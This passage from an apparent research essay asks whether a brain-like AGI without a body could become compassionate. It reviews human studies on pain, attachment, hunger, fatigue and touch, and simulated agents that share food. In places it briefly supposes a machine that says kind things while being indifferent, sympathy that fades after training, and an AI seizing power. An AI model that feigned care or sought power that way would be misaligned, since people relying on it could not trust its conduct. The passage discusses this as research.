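A bodiless machine with the circuit could therefore be indifferent to Tom's burn, sympathetic about the wrong things, or about as sympathetic as Ana. A conversation might not reveal which, because a machine of any of the three kinds could say what a kind person would say. Millidge suggests showing a system test scenes during training to measure how much empathy it has and for what. With Byrnes's circuit, developers could record the sympathy reward directly while the machine watched a burn, a lost chess game and a hungry child.

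An indifferent machine would show nothing for any of them. It might still bring Tom ice if he was paying for the service, because its conduct would depend entirely on its other rewards. Indifference is the most likely result if the machine has never registered displeasure, or if its predictor keeps learning after its body is gone.

A machine with misdirected sympathy would respond strongly to the chess game and little or not at all to the burn. It could be harder to live with than an indifferent machine, since it would be strongly motivated to help people in ways they didn't want. Its sympathy might also extend to things that don't suffer. Byrnes mentions concern for teddy bears and Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA as human examples of sympathy going too far. If empathy grows with similarity, as Millidge expects, a machine that minded only failure might respond more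 to a program that kept crashing than to a person in pain, unless the circuit's detectors limited its sympathy to people.

A machine with preserved sympathy would respond to the burn much as Ana does. Setting w very high so that it had further to fall could backfire, because a machine that found Tom's pain unbearable might learn to look away from him. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares other people's distress to rubbish in a park. He would pick up a single piece of litter, but if someone had emptied a whole skip there, he would go and sit somewhere else.

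The developers would also have to repeat the test, because a machine that passed at the end of training could change later. If Tom's burn brought −8 in the first month and −2 in the sixth, the machine would be losing its sympathy, even if it still fetched the ice.

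## What people with altered pain or sensation show about compassion

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are in something like the position of a machine that has never felt a burn. In this rare condition, the thin nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals are missing or defective from birth. People who have it can break a bone or scald a hand without noticing, and some injure themselves severely as children. If Ana minds Tom's burn only because of her own past burns, someone with this condition should feel very little when watching him grab the hot pan.

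### Growing up without pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared people who had the condition with people who felt pain normally. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) reports that the study had 12 patients and a large comparison group. The patients showed no discomfort when the researchers pricked or pinched their skin, pressed hard on it, or exposed it to temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

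In one test, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how painful various events would be for another person, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. In another, they watched clips from Stupidvideos.com of accidents such as a gymnast falling off the horizontal bar or a boxer badly hurting an ankle. The clips contained no cries or pained faces, so viewers had to work out the pain from the accident itself. The researchers tested facial expressions separately.

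| Test | Patients' results against the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Rating painful events described in words | No difference |
| Recognising pain in faces | Very similar |
| Rating accidents without cries or pained faces | Lower and more varied ratings, with weaker aversive emotion |
| Questionnaire on emotional empathy in general | No difference |

The patients knew that drilling a tooth hurts, and they could see pain in a face. They had trouble judging another person's pain mainly when the accident was the only clue.

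Danziger (2013), in *Empathie et douleur*, writes that patients who scored high on a questionnaire about general empathy judged other people's pain correctly, while those who scored low greatly underestimated it. In the comparison group, the scores didn't predict the ratings. Danziger thinks that someone who can't react to an injury with their own body has to make an effort to imagine what the victim is going through, and that empathy drives this effort. That is plausible, but with only 12 patients, one or two unusual people can change a correlation a good deal.

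Having felt pain doesn't make people accurate judges of other people's pain either. Danziger cites an emergency department study in which patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average and nurses rated it at 4.2. Relatives of people with chronic pain are better than others at reading pain in a face, but physiotherapists who treat such people clearly underestimate it. The physiotherapists had presumably been injured themselves at some point, so something other than inexperience of pain, perhaps professional habit, must explain their mistakes.

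The patients' weaker emotion during the clips might seem to show that they cared less. But the formula for sympathy reward also includes how much pain the observer infers. If Ana infers a pain of 5 from the boxer's fall and everything else is as it was with Tom's burn, her reward is again −8. A patient whose link from pain to displeasure is just as strong (w = 0.8) but who infers a pain of only 3 gets

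−(1 × 2 × 0.8 × 3) = −4.8

The patient may react less than Ana because they notice less pain in others, even though they care just as much about the pain they do notice. The experiment can't distinguish this from a weaker link between noticing pain and caring about it. The difference would matter for a machine, because better information about injuries would fix a failure to notice pain but wouldn't strengthen a weak link.

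Nobody in the experiment had a chance to help anyone, so it doesn't show whether the patients would have helped the boxer. Their normal scores on the empathy questionnaire are some evidence that they hadn't grown up callous, though people may describe themselves as kinder than they are.

### What shared brain activity can prove

In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients and 13 other people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates where the brain is active from changes in the blood. The participants looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations and of faces in pain, and tried to imagine how each person felt. In a passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers said they had expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate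 cortex. Both regions are active when people are in pain, and usually also when they see someone else in pain.

That overlap had persuaded many researchers that people understand another person's pain by partly reliving their own. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both regions also responded in the patients, who had no pain to relive. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the activity might instead reflect how emotionally unpleasant the pictures were.

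The patients' brain responses differed in some ways from the comparison group's. In the comparison group, people with more activity in the insula and midcingulate cortex also showed more physical arousal, but in the patients the two were unrelated. The more empathic patients also showed more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another person's perspective. This activity was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, when they looked at injured body parts, and in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back, when they looked at faces. This fits Danziger's idea that the patients were working out something that other people pick up automatically.

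Even in people who feel pain, the overlap in brain activity between their own pain and other people's doesn't show that the brain processes both in the same way. A scan averages over blocks of tissue about two millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the two could activate different cells in the same block. Ochsner and colleagues (2008) also found differences between whole regions. Both kinds of pain activated the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, but only people's own pain activated parts of the insula that process signals from the body, while other people's pain activated regions involved in reading social cues.

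Inferring pain from activity in a particular brain region is also risky. The anterior insula responds to many emotional sights unrelated to injury. Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* describes a 2015 study that presented another part of the insula as the brain's "ouch center". Researchers later found that this area also responds to painless stimuli.

A brain scan is even less informative about whether someone wants to help. Danziger (2013) describes a study in which acupuncturists watched needles going into a patient. Emotional regions of their brains responded much less than those of other doctors, but this doesn't mean they cared less about their patients. In another study, men watched someone who had earlier treated them selfishly experience pain. Their usual response to another person's pain was weaker, and activity in a reward region rose with their desire for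 revenge. Byrnes needs this sort of human evidence for the part of his circuit that deals with enemies.

### Temporary pain relief

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by reducing people's own pain and checking whether they respond less to other people's. Markus Rütgen and colleagues did this by giving volunteers a placebo pill they believed was a painkiller. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) recounts that those who took the pill had less empathy for another person's pain than those who took nothing, and found it less unpleasant to witness. Their left anterior insula and midcingulate cortex were also less active. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, cancelled the placebo's effect on both their own pain and their empathy. Another group got similar ratings with real painkillers.

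Hypnosis that dulls a person's own pain also seems to reduce their brain's response to other people's pain. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) tested 20 people, though three moved too much or produced unusable scans. An anaesthetist used hypnosis to make each volunteer's right hand less sensitive, after which it took about 1.3 degrees more heat to cause pain. The volunteers then looked at photographs of hands undergoing painful or painless procedures. In their normal state, the painful photographs produced extra activity in the right amygdala, the left anterior insula and several other regions, but under hypnosis it disappeared. Occasional pictures of other body parts still produced a strong response, so the volunteers weren't simply drowsy. However, Braboszcz and colleagues couldn't ask them during the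 scan how the photographs made them feel, so the experiment doesn't show whether their concern changed too.

If Ana reacts to Tom's burned right hand by simulating a burn in her own right hand, then numbing that hand should weaken her reaction. Hartmann and colleagues tested this and published their predictions before collecting data, so they couldn't adjust the hypothesis to suit the results. They rubbed an inert gel on each volunteer's right hand and called it a powerful anaesthetic, then rubbed a second gel on the left hand and said, truthfully, that it had no effect. To convince volunteers that the first gel worked, they gave both hands electric shocks that were supposedly equal but secretly weaker on the right.

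The researchers recruited 78 people and excluded 33, 20 of them because the placebo didn't work. The remaining 45 then looked at pictures of left and right hands in everyday accidents. Ratings ran from 0 to 8, and each figure below is the average for painful events minus the average for harmless ones.

| What the volunteers rated | Left hand | Right hand (placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own pain from electric shocks | 5.26 | 3.64 |
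| The pain of the person in the picture | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| How unpleasant the picture was to look at | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The placebo gel reduced the volunteers' own pain by nearly a third but did not similarly lower their ratings of pain in other people's right hands. Those ratings were about eight times more likely if the gel made no difference than if it produced the predicted drop. For ratings of unpleasantness, the same comparison favored no difference by about 14 to 1. The anterior insula responded more strongly to the right hands, the opposite of the prediction.

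The placebo might still have dulled the volunteers' reactions to both hands. The volunteers rated the painful pictures at 4.08 for unpleasantness, while 38 people who had seen the pictures earlier without any gel rated them at 5.05. But the earlier group had also rated other pictures and answered more questions, and Hartmann and colleagues thought of the comparison only after seeing their main results. The difference is a reason to run another experiment with a proper control group.

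The placebo studies are consistent with each other if people share how bad someone's pain is more than where it is. Similarly, *Pain suffering and the self* reports that when people born without a limb see someone injured in that limb, regions involved in emotional empathy respond, including the anterior insula. People do seem to match another person's body to their own to some extent. Danziger (2013) cites experiments in which watching a needle enter a muscle in someone's hand weakened the brain's commands to the same muscle in the observer's own hand, while watching a needle enter a tomato had no such effect. This response might prepare people to protect themselves, but they don't need it to recognize that the needle hurts.

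Other people's pain also influences one's own. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riecansky and Lamm, 2019) describes an experiment in which heat hurt people more while they watched an actor being burned. The effect was stronger in those who liked the actor.

All these volunteers had been getting hurt since they learned to walk. Temporary relief can therefore show that the brain uses some of the same machinery for both kinds of pain, but it can't show that anyone needs to have felt pain to care. On Byrnes's account, Ana's link from pain to displeasure formed over years of injuries, so a pill would hardly change it in an afternoon. It would have to act later in the circuit, perhaps on the displeasure itself. If a brain-like AGI worked the same way, developers who turned down its displeasure to spare it pain might also turn down its sympathy, even if everything it had learned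 about pain stayed intact.

### Spinal cord injury and chronic pain

People with spinal cord injuries usually lose sensation after a lifetime of having it, like the machine whose developers switched off its virtual body. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) compared 15 people who had complete injuries at chest level with 15 uninjured people. On a standard empathy questionnaire, the injured group averaged 55.1 and the uninjured group 67.6. The injured group scored lower both on taking other people's perspective (16.4 against 20.6) and on concern for them (16.7 against 20.4).

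Galli and colleagues also showed both groups pictures of a hand touched by either a needle or a cotton bud and asked them to press a button to say whether the touch was painful. The injured group took 942 milliseconds on average to classify the needle pictures, compared with 790 for the uninjured group, but the groups did not reliably differ on the cotton bud pictures. Galli and colleagues see the delay as a sign of a weaker reaction to other people's pain, but people who have spent months in hospital might instead be slower because needles upset them.

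Chronic pain may explain these people's lower empathy better than the loss of feeling in their legs. They all had chronic pain, but they still had normal feeling in their hands, and the pictures showed hands. Those who had found their pain most unpleasant over eight months reported the least concern for others (a correlation of −0.62), though their pain in the past week showed no significant relationship. Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, had normal empathy scores, so too much pain may be worse for empathy than feeling none.

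The evidence is still limited. Galli and colleagues tested many correlations in a small group, and a correlation can't show whether the pain reduced people's concern or something else affected both. An earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries scored higher than others on perspective taking. Their injuries were higher up, in the neck, but incomplete, and the researchers didn't account for chronic pain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test people with spinal injuries but no chronic pain, and people with chronic pain but intact spines.

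If chronic pain is responsible, Byrnes's circuit may explain why. Ana can feel for Tom only because her attention briefly shifts away from her own body, and constant pain might keep pulling it back. The same problem could affect a machine given pain to keep its sympathy from fading. If the pain were constant rather than occasional, the machine might attend to little else.

Losing other bodily signals may matter more than losing pain. *Walking a fine line* (Newton, 2013) cites a study of people with primary autonomic failure, in whom the nerves that regulate things like heart rate and blood pressure stop working properly. They scored significantly lower than healthy people of the same age and sex on the empathy questionnaire that Danziger's patients completed. This fits Byrnes's proposal that physical arousal strengthens sympathy, though the illness could also lower scores in other ways, such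 as by making people tired and worried.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths can feel pain but show little concern for others. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* cites clinical research by Blair in which they were as good as other people, or even better, at working out what others think and feel, but lacked the emotional reactions and sympathy. This evidence is firmer than what Byrnes draws from a few acquaintances, and it supports the same conclusion.

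It doesn't follow that pain contributes nothing. In the formula, sympathy can fail at different points. A psychopath might have learned the same link as Ana, with a w of 0.8, but have an arousal of 0.1 where hers is 2. When Tom burns his hand, the psychopath's reward is

−(1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 5) = −0.4

which is probably too little to get anyone out of a chair. Telling the psychopath how much burns hurt wouldn't help, because the inferred pain is already 5. It might well help a patient who had underestimated the burn. A developer whose machine ignored people in pain would need to know which of these problems it had.

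The same review describes people with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying and expressing their own emotions. They score low on empathy questionnaires, and their anterior cingulate cortex responds less to other people's pain. This suggests that compassion depends on access to one's own feelings in general, not just pain. But something else could cause both the alexithymia and the reduced empathy, and people with alexithymia may score low partly because they find it hard to answer questions about how other people make them feel.

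### The drives these people kept

People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack one drive but have nearly all the others. They get hungry and can be frightened, and most grow up in families that look after them. They can feel touch, though ShockMD notes that they can't always feel temperature. They also grieve. *Tension type headache as unique pain* describes a patient whose only physical pain was a headache, which the case report connects with the loss of a loved one. Jarrett suggests that the patients in the scanner may have used feelings such as grief or rejection to understand physical pain.

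The compassion of people with altered pain or sensation doesn't show that a machine with no unpleasant feelings could develop compassion. There may be no human case that could show this, since a baby who didn't mind hunger or lack of air would be unlikely to survive. Even children who grow up deprived of touch and care have hunger and pain to learn from.

Damasio can accept the results on pain fairly easily, because people who don't notice their injuries still have living bodies and are in more danger than most. The findings on autonomic failure also fit his view, because they concern the signals a body uses to keep itself alive. Psychopathy remains a problem for the idea that vulnerability leads to care, especially since psychopaths grow up as dependent on other people as anyone else.

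Byrnes's circuit explains more of the details. A patient who has cried from grief could learn from that what a crying face means, but could not learn about twisted ankles this way. This matches the normal results for faces and the weaker reactions to accidents. The patients who judged the accidents correctly may have carried over a general idea of things going badly, as Millidge's theory would allow. But Byrnes could have explained almost any result after the fact, because his predictor learns from displeasure of every kind. None of these studies tested the riskier prediction that these patients react as strongly as anyone to another person's nausea or grief, which they have felt themselves, and less strongly only to injuries.

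The patients who best made up for missing pain by using their imagination were those with the most emotional empathy, which psychopaths lack. This weakens an argument someone might draw from these patients, that an AI can do without human drives because it could presumably imagine Tom's situation at least as well as they could. Carlsmith's proposal is largely unaffected, because an AI doesn't need sympathy to refuse to seize power. Hawkins could argue that psychopaths hurt people because they want money, status or excitement, and that a machine needn't want any of these.

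## What hunger, fatigue, touch and attachment contribute to human values

People who can't feel pain still have most other drives, which may be why they grow up caring about others. If so, a machine with no bodily drives would lack much more than these patients do.

A drive can affect kindness in two ways. It can help a value form in childhood, as when a boy comes to love the grandmother who feeds him. It can also change how someone behaves for an hour or two, as when the same boy, now grown, misses lunch and snaps at her. He still loves her, and his irritability passes once he eats. Only the effects in childhood bear on whether a machine would form a value without the drive. But most experiments follow adults for a few hours or days, because it would be unethical to raise children without food or touch.

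### Attachment

Attachment keeps an infant close to someone who can protect it. A key assumption of attachment theory is that children who feel secure are more likely to feel concern for others and to help them (Martins, Santos and colleagues, 2022, *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*).

In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought infants loved their mothers because mothers fed them, which would make attachment a by-product of hunger. Harry Harlow tested this in the 1950s by taking infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother for much of the day even when only the wire mother supplied milk, so hunger does not explain where they went for comfort.

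Soft cloth wasn't enough for normal development. Monkeys that grew up without a real mother or other young monkeys behaved strangely with their own kind as adults, and many of the females that later gave birth ignored or attacked their infants. This is strong evidence that monkeys need company early in life to become adequate parents. But isolation deprived them of a living mother, play and practice, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

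The best human evidence comes from Romania, where many abandoned children grew up in institutions with few staff. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. Researchers recruited 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months and drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families. Bucharest had so little foster care that the researchers had to set up their own network. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the care and not to families choosing the healthiest children.

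*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines nearly 20 years of results from the trial. Children in the foster group had fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child doesn't seek or respond to comfort. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far people typically are from the average). Their IQs were 0.39 standard deviations higher. Foster care had no reliable effect on aggression and similar problems. The trial may understate what families do for children, because all but 13 of those in the other group had also moved to families by age 18.

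*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports on the outcome closest to compassion. Callous-unemotional traits include low empathy, little guilt and limited concern for others. Humphreys and colleagues measured them at age 12 in 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions scored higher. Among boys, those placed with foster families scored lower than those who had stayed in ordinary care. The benefit seemed to depend on how well the caregiver responded to the boy's distress, not on the caregiver's warmth.

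This finding is less certain than it sounds. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* that the average scores of the trial's two groups didn't differ significantly when boys and girls were combined. Children in ordinary care were 7.2 times more likely to score at least two standard deviations above the average, but with a cut-off that high, a handful of children may account for the figure. Nobody assigned responsive caregivers at random, either, so some boys may simply have been easier to comfort.

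Callousness in neglected children may also be a defence. Pasalich and colleagues describe a theory that some of them start out emotionally reactive and learn to suppress their feelings. A machine without attachment would never have had those feelings, so such a child is a poor guide to it. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* offers another explanation based on the same trial, which is that deprivation disrupts children's ability to learn by association, and this leads to social problems. A brain-like AGI could presumably learn associations well.

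Hardship may make some people more sensitive to others' suffering rather than callous. In interviews for *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*, Irish adults who had suffered as children, some of them in institutions, said it had affected them this way. These are self-reports, and the survivors of institutions often helped other survivors.

The Romanian children felt hunger and pain but often had nobody who came when they cried, and on average they became more callous. Danziger's patients felt no pain, but most probably had families who looked after them, and their empathy scores were normal. This comparison is far from conclusive, since it rests on only 12 patients and one trial, but it suggests that how other people respond to a child's distress matters more than whether the child can feel every kind of distress.

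The friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's circuit may explain how hunger and fear contribute to compassion. If a father comes whenever his child is cold, hungry or frightened, the child would soon see him as a friend. Hunger and fear might therefore contribute mainly by giving somebody the chance to relieve them.

### Touch and loneliness

Human skin has nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking and send signals to the insula, a brain region that also responds to pain. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* describes people with abnormally few of these fibres. When they watch one person stroke another, they rate the touch as less pleasant than other people do, and their insula doesn't show the usual response. So feeling pleasant touch may help people empathise with others' pleasure, somewhat as feeling pain helps them empathise with others' injuries. But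 these ratings don't show whether touch makes people care about each other, and the brain evidence is inconsistent. In one study, the back of the insula responded similarly to felt and observed stroking, while another found opposite patterns.

Children's sense of their own bodies may also affect how they treat others. *Role of Institutionalization in Interoception, Emotion Regulation, and Prosocial Behavior* found that preschool children in institutions were less cooperative than other children, and that how well children could detect when something was in time with their own heartbeat predicted how cooperative they were. This is only a correlation, and institutions differ from families in many other ways.

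An animal also senses through touch whether it is alone. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), the study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory mentioned earlier, Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice that had grown up together and later reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, up to five days, the more contact it sought during a ten-minute reunion. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Loneliness thus behaves like the deficits in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, growing in isolation and shrinking in company.

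Liu and colleagues found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active when a mouse is alone and another that is active when it has company. The second group inhibits the first. When Liu's team used light to switch on the first group in mice that had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, so the experience was evidently unpleasant.

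Mice that spent three days able to hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, then sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Inspired by Harlow, the researchers then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice were less eager for company, but the same number of trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons, although the researchers recorded only 15 in that test. A second strain of mice showed no preference for the cloth.

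This is strong evidence that mice have an innate need for company and that touch helps to satisfy it. It is much weaker evidence about compassion, because a piece of cloth can partly satisfy a lonely mouse, and the mouse presumably doesn't care about the cloth's welfare. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes attributes loneliness and love to circuits separate from the one that produces compassion.

Another experiment is especially relevant to a learner that never had touch. When Liu and colleagues gave normal mice a drug that dulled touch just before a reunion, the mice kept seeking contact for longer, as if it didn't satisfy them. But mice that had lacked certain touch neurons all their lives sought less contact than normal mice after isolation, and seemed to miss company less.

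### From parental care to morality

Loneliness explains why an animal wants others nearby, but not why it wants them to be well. In her 2011 book *Braintrust*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland traces this concern to parental care. She argues that evolution first gave animals circuits for looking after themselves, which make hunger, cold and injury unpleasant. In mammals, whose young are born helpless, evolution modified these circuits so that a threat to an infant distresses its mother much as a threat to herself would. The hormones oxytocin and vasopressin play a large part in this. In some species, care then spread to mates, relatives and friends, and people developed customs and laws for living together in larger groups.

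Some of Churchland's evidence comes from voles. Prairie voles tend to stay with one mate, while montane voles don't, and the two species have receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in different parts of the brain. That supports the link between these hormones and bonding, but the step from bonding to morality is harder to test. Parental love can work against morality, as when a manager gives her son a job that somebody else deserved.

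If Churchland is right, evolution built human care out of bodily self-protection, but a new learner wouldn't necessarily have to repeat that history. A drive to protect others might work without hunger or cold, provided someone could write that drive in code. Her account also highlights the difference between an infant's wish to be held and a parent's wish to hold the infant. A machine with only an infant's attachment would want comfort but might not want to give any.

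### Hunger and generosity

Hunger regulates the body's energy, and the value most likely to develop from it is a willingness to share. A child who has wanted food and received it from someone else might learn to do the same for others. There is little direct evidence for this, and Harlow's experiments with monkeys are evidence against the related idea that feeding creates attachment.

Researchers have mostly studied what happens when adults miss a meal. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 795 people in all. In the largest, the researchers approached people outside a cafeteria either before or after lunch and asked them to divide something with a stranger. Hungry people who had €6 to divide gave away €2.60 on average, and those who had eaten gave €2.67. The researchers told 197 other people the €2.67 figure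 and asked them to guess how much the hungry people gave. The average guess was €1.96.

The results were similar when people divided food. Out of ten packs of nuts, hungry people gave away 5.19 and those who had eaten gave 5.39, which wasn't a reliable difference. Across the four studies, hungry people were less generous or cooperative by only 0.073 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The difference was slightly larger (0.108) in tasks where the other person couldn't respond, so being selfish carried no risk.

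Other findings on hunger are inconsistent. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports that very hungry people and very full people both rejected more unfair offers than people in between. But Häusser and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that missing a meal barely affects the generosity of German students. They did not study famine or long-term hunger, and their results provide little evidence about how generosity develops in childhood.

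Another popular idea, that physical warmth makes people kinder, is no longer well supported by the original experiment. In 2008, Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that 54 per cent of people who had briefly held a warm pack chose a gift for a friend over one for themselves, compared with 25 per cent of those who had held a cold one. Only 53 people took part. In 2014, Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the experiment with 861 people and did not find the effect. Babies may still learn to connect warmth with the people who hold them.

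### Fatigue and helping

Fatigue makes people rest, but how it shapes their values isn't obvious. It may help them appreciate other people's effort. Someone who had never been tired might not understand how hard it is for a friend to sit up all night with a sick child. This is speculation, since the research on fatigue and kindness is mostly about the immediate effects of losing sleep.

In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) compared 23 people after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to help in various situations, such as when a stranger was struggling with bags of groceries. Their average rating was 3.88 after sleeping and 3.59 after staying awake, and it fell for both friends and strangers. After the sleepless night, they also gave up sooner on a dull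 task that paid a dollar a minute, but neither this loss of effort nor changes in mood explained the drop in willingness to help.

Ben Simon and colleagues also followed 136 people at home for four days. People were less willing to help after sleeping badly, though the number of hours they slept made no reliable difference.

Both of these studies measured what people said they would do. To measure real behaviour, the researchers analysed more than three million American charitable donations. The amounts were about 10 per cent lower in the week when the clocks went forward and people lost an hour of sleep. Donations didn't fall in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks, but the estimate for those two states is so imprecise (0.02 ± 0.08, against −0.11 ± 0.04 elsewhere) that the difference could be chance. *The new science of sleep* reports that losing an hour of sleep also makes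 people less likely to vote, sign petitions and volunteer.

Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that tired people help a little less, but not that tiredness creates or destroys a value. The people who stayed awake all night still cared about their friends, and they were more willing to help when they had slept.

### The losses that would matter most

The table distinguishes between evidence that a drive helps to form values and evidence that it briefly changes behaviour. It includes pain for comparison.

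| Drive | Value it might help form | Evidence that it helps form the value | Evidence of a short-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Trust and concern for others | Strong in monkeys, moderate in children | Little |
| Parental care | Concern for the helpless, then for others | Plausible as evolutionary history but hard to test | Some, from hormones and bonding in voles |
| Touch and the need for company | Friendship and pleasure in others' comfort | Weak in people, moderate in mice | Strong in mice |
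| Pain | Minding other people's injuries | Moderate for noticing injuries, weak for caring in general | Mixed |
| Hunger | Sharing | Very weak | Fairly good evidence of little or no effect |
| Warmth | Kindness | Very weak | A well-known result failed to replicate |
| Fatigue | Appreciation of effort | Almost none | Moderate, for slightly less helping |

The most serious losses for a learner without a body would probably be the need for comfort and the drive to look after someone. The Romanian boys seem to have benefited from caregivers who responded to their distress. Nobody could comfort a machine that was never distressed, so if Byrnes is right about how people become friends, it would have one less reason to see anyone as a friend.

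The Romanian children needed care and didn't get enough of it, whereas a machine without attachment wouldn't need it. The mice that had never had normal touch are closer to the machine's position, and they were less interested in company, not desperate for it. The machine might therefore be aloof rather than damaged. It would have no grudge against people, but also no particular reason to keep a dying patient company.

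Giving the machine a need for company wouldn't by itself solve this, because it might want to be with the patient without caring whether she was in pain. The drive to look after someone matters more because it is aimed at the other person's welfare.

Losing hunger should matter less, provided the machine had other needs that people could meet. Losing fatigue might even be an advantage, because if the machine cared about the patient, it would answer her call at five in the morning as readily as at noon.

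## Building substitutes for bodily drives

If a machine without a body would lack the drives that help make people kind, its developers could try to build replacements. They might give it virtual injuries, a battery it has to keep charged, a reward tied to how patients say they feel, or something like a parent's concern for a child. Nobody can test these on a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers have tested a very simple version on software agents that each had a single number for energy and could feed each other.

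### Agents that could share food

Yoshida and Man took the idea from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who put capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh and found that they would share food when only one of them could reach it. In the simulated version, one agent, the possessor, controls all the food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, the possessor either eats the food or passes it to its partner, and whichever agent gets the food then has high energy. An agent with high energy that goes without food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets some. A run ends early if either agent spends ten steps in a row with low energy.

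Yoshida and Man trained possessors 20 times in each of four conditions. In the first, only the possessor's own energy mattered to it. In the second, it could also see its partner's energy, which gave it cognitive empathy. In the third, it couldn't see its partner's energy, but half of the partner's deficit counted as its own (homeostatic coupling). The fourth condition combined sight and coupling.

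Possessors without coupling rarely passed any food, whether or not they could see that their partner was starving. With coupling, both agents usually stayed fed. Coupled possessors that couldn't see their partner's state passed food constantly, while those that could see it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

The experiment separates knowing about another's need from caring about it. But the failures without coupling were almost inevitable, because an agent that counts only its own deficit can never do better than to eat the food it has.

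A third world, in which both agents moved around a field, was a fairer test of whether vulnerable agents come to care about each other. Either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Christov-Moore and colleagues would expect care to develop under such conditions, but without coupling the agents didn't learn to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and they discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, so a rescue 2,000 steps away was worth about two billionths as much as one now. Agents with more foresight might have kept each other alive in case they later needed rescuing themselves.

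### How much coupling it takes

In the food-sharing world, Yoshida and Man give high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy a desirability of 0.05. An agent's deficit D is the negative natural logarithm of this number, which is 0.051 for high energy and 2.996 for low. The possessor tries to reduce

D = D possessor + k × D partner

where k is the coupling weight, which Yoshida and Man set at 0.5.

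Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the possessor eats, nothing changes, and the total deficit is 0.051 + 2.996k. If it passes the food, its partner recovers, but it runs a 10 per cent risk of going hungry itself. Its own expected deficit is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996, or 0.346. Looking one step ahead, sharing pays when

0.346 + 0.051k < 0.051 + 2.996k

which is true when k is above 0.1. With k at 0.5, the totals are 0.37 for sharing and 1.55 for eating.

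The threshold of 0.1 is simply the possessor's risk of going hungry. The desirability figures cancel out, because hunger is equally bad for both agents. The same calculation gives different thresholds in other situations:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Sharing pays when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.1 |
| High | High | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1 |
| Low | High | 10 |

A possessor with a k of 0.5 feeds itself when it is hungry and shares when only its partner is hungry. With a k above 1, it feeds its partner first even when both are hungry. With a k above 10, it would go hungry to spare a well-fed partner a 10 per cent risk, and after ten steps without food it would starve and could no longer feed the partner. Trained agents also take later steps into account, but the table shows why more coupling isn't always better.

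It also helps explain why possessors passed food so often when they couldn't see. With k at 0.5, a well-fed possessor should share once it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its partner is hungry. After only two steps without food, that chance is 19 per cent.

### Reading another agent's need

Until then, the simulation had supplied the partner's true energy level, but Yoshida and Man next made the possessor infer it. Each agent had an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy, much as a face might show hunger. The possessor learned to read its own energy from its own expression, then used what it had learned to estimate its partner's energy from the partner's expression.

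They tested this in the food-sharing world and in a row of five squares, where the possessor had to carry food from one end to a partner trapped at the other. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Possessor | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
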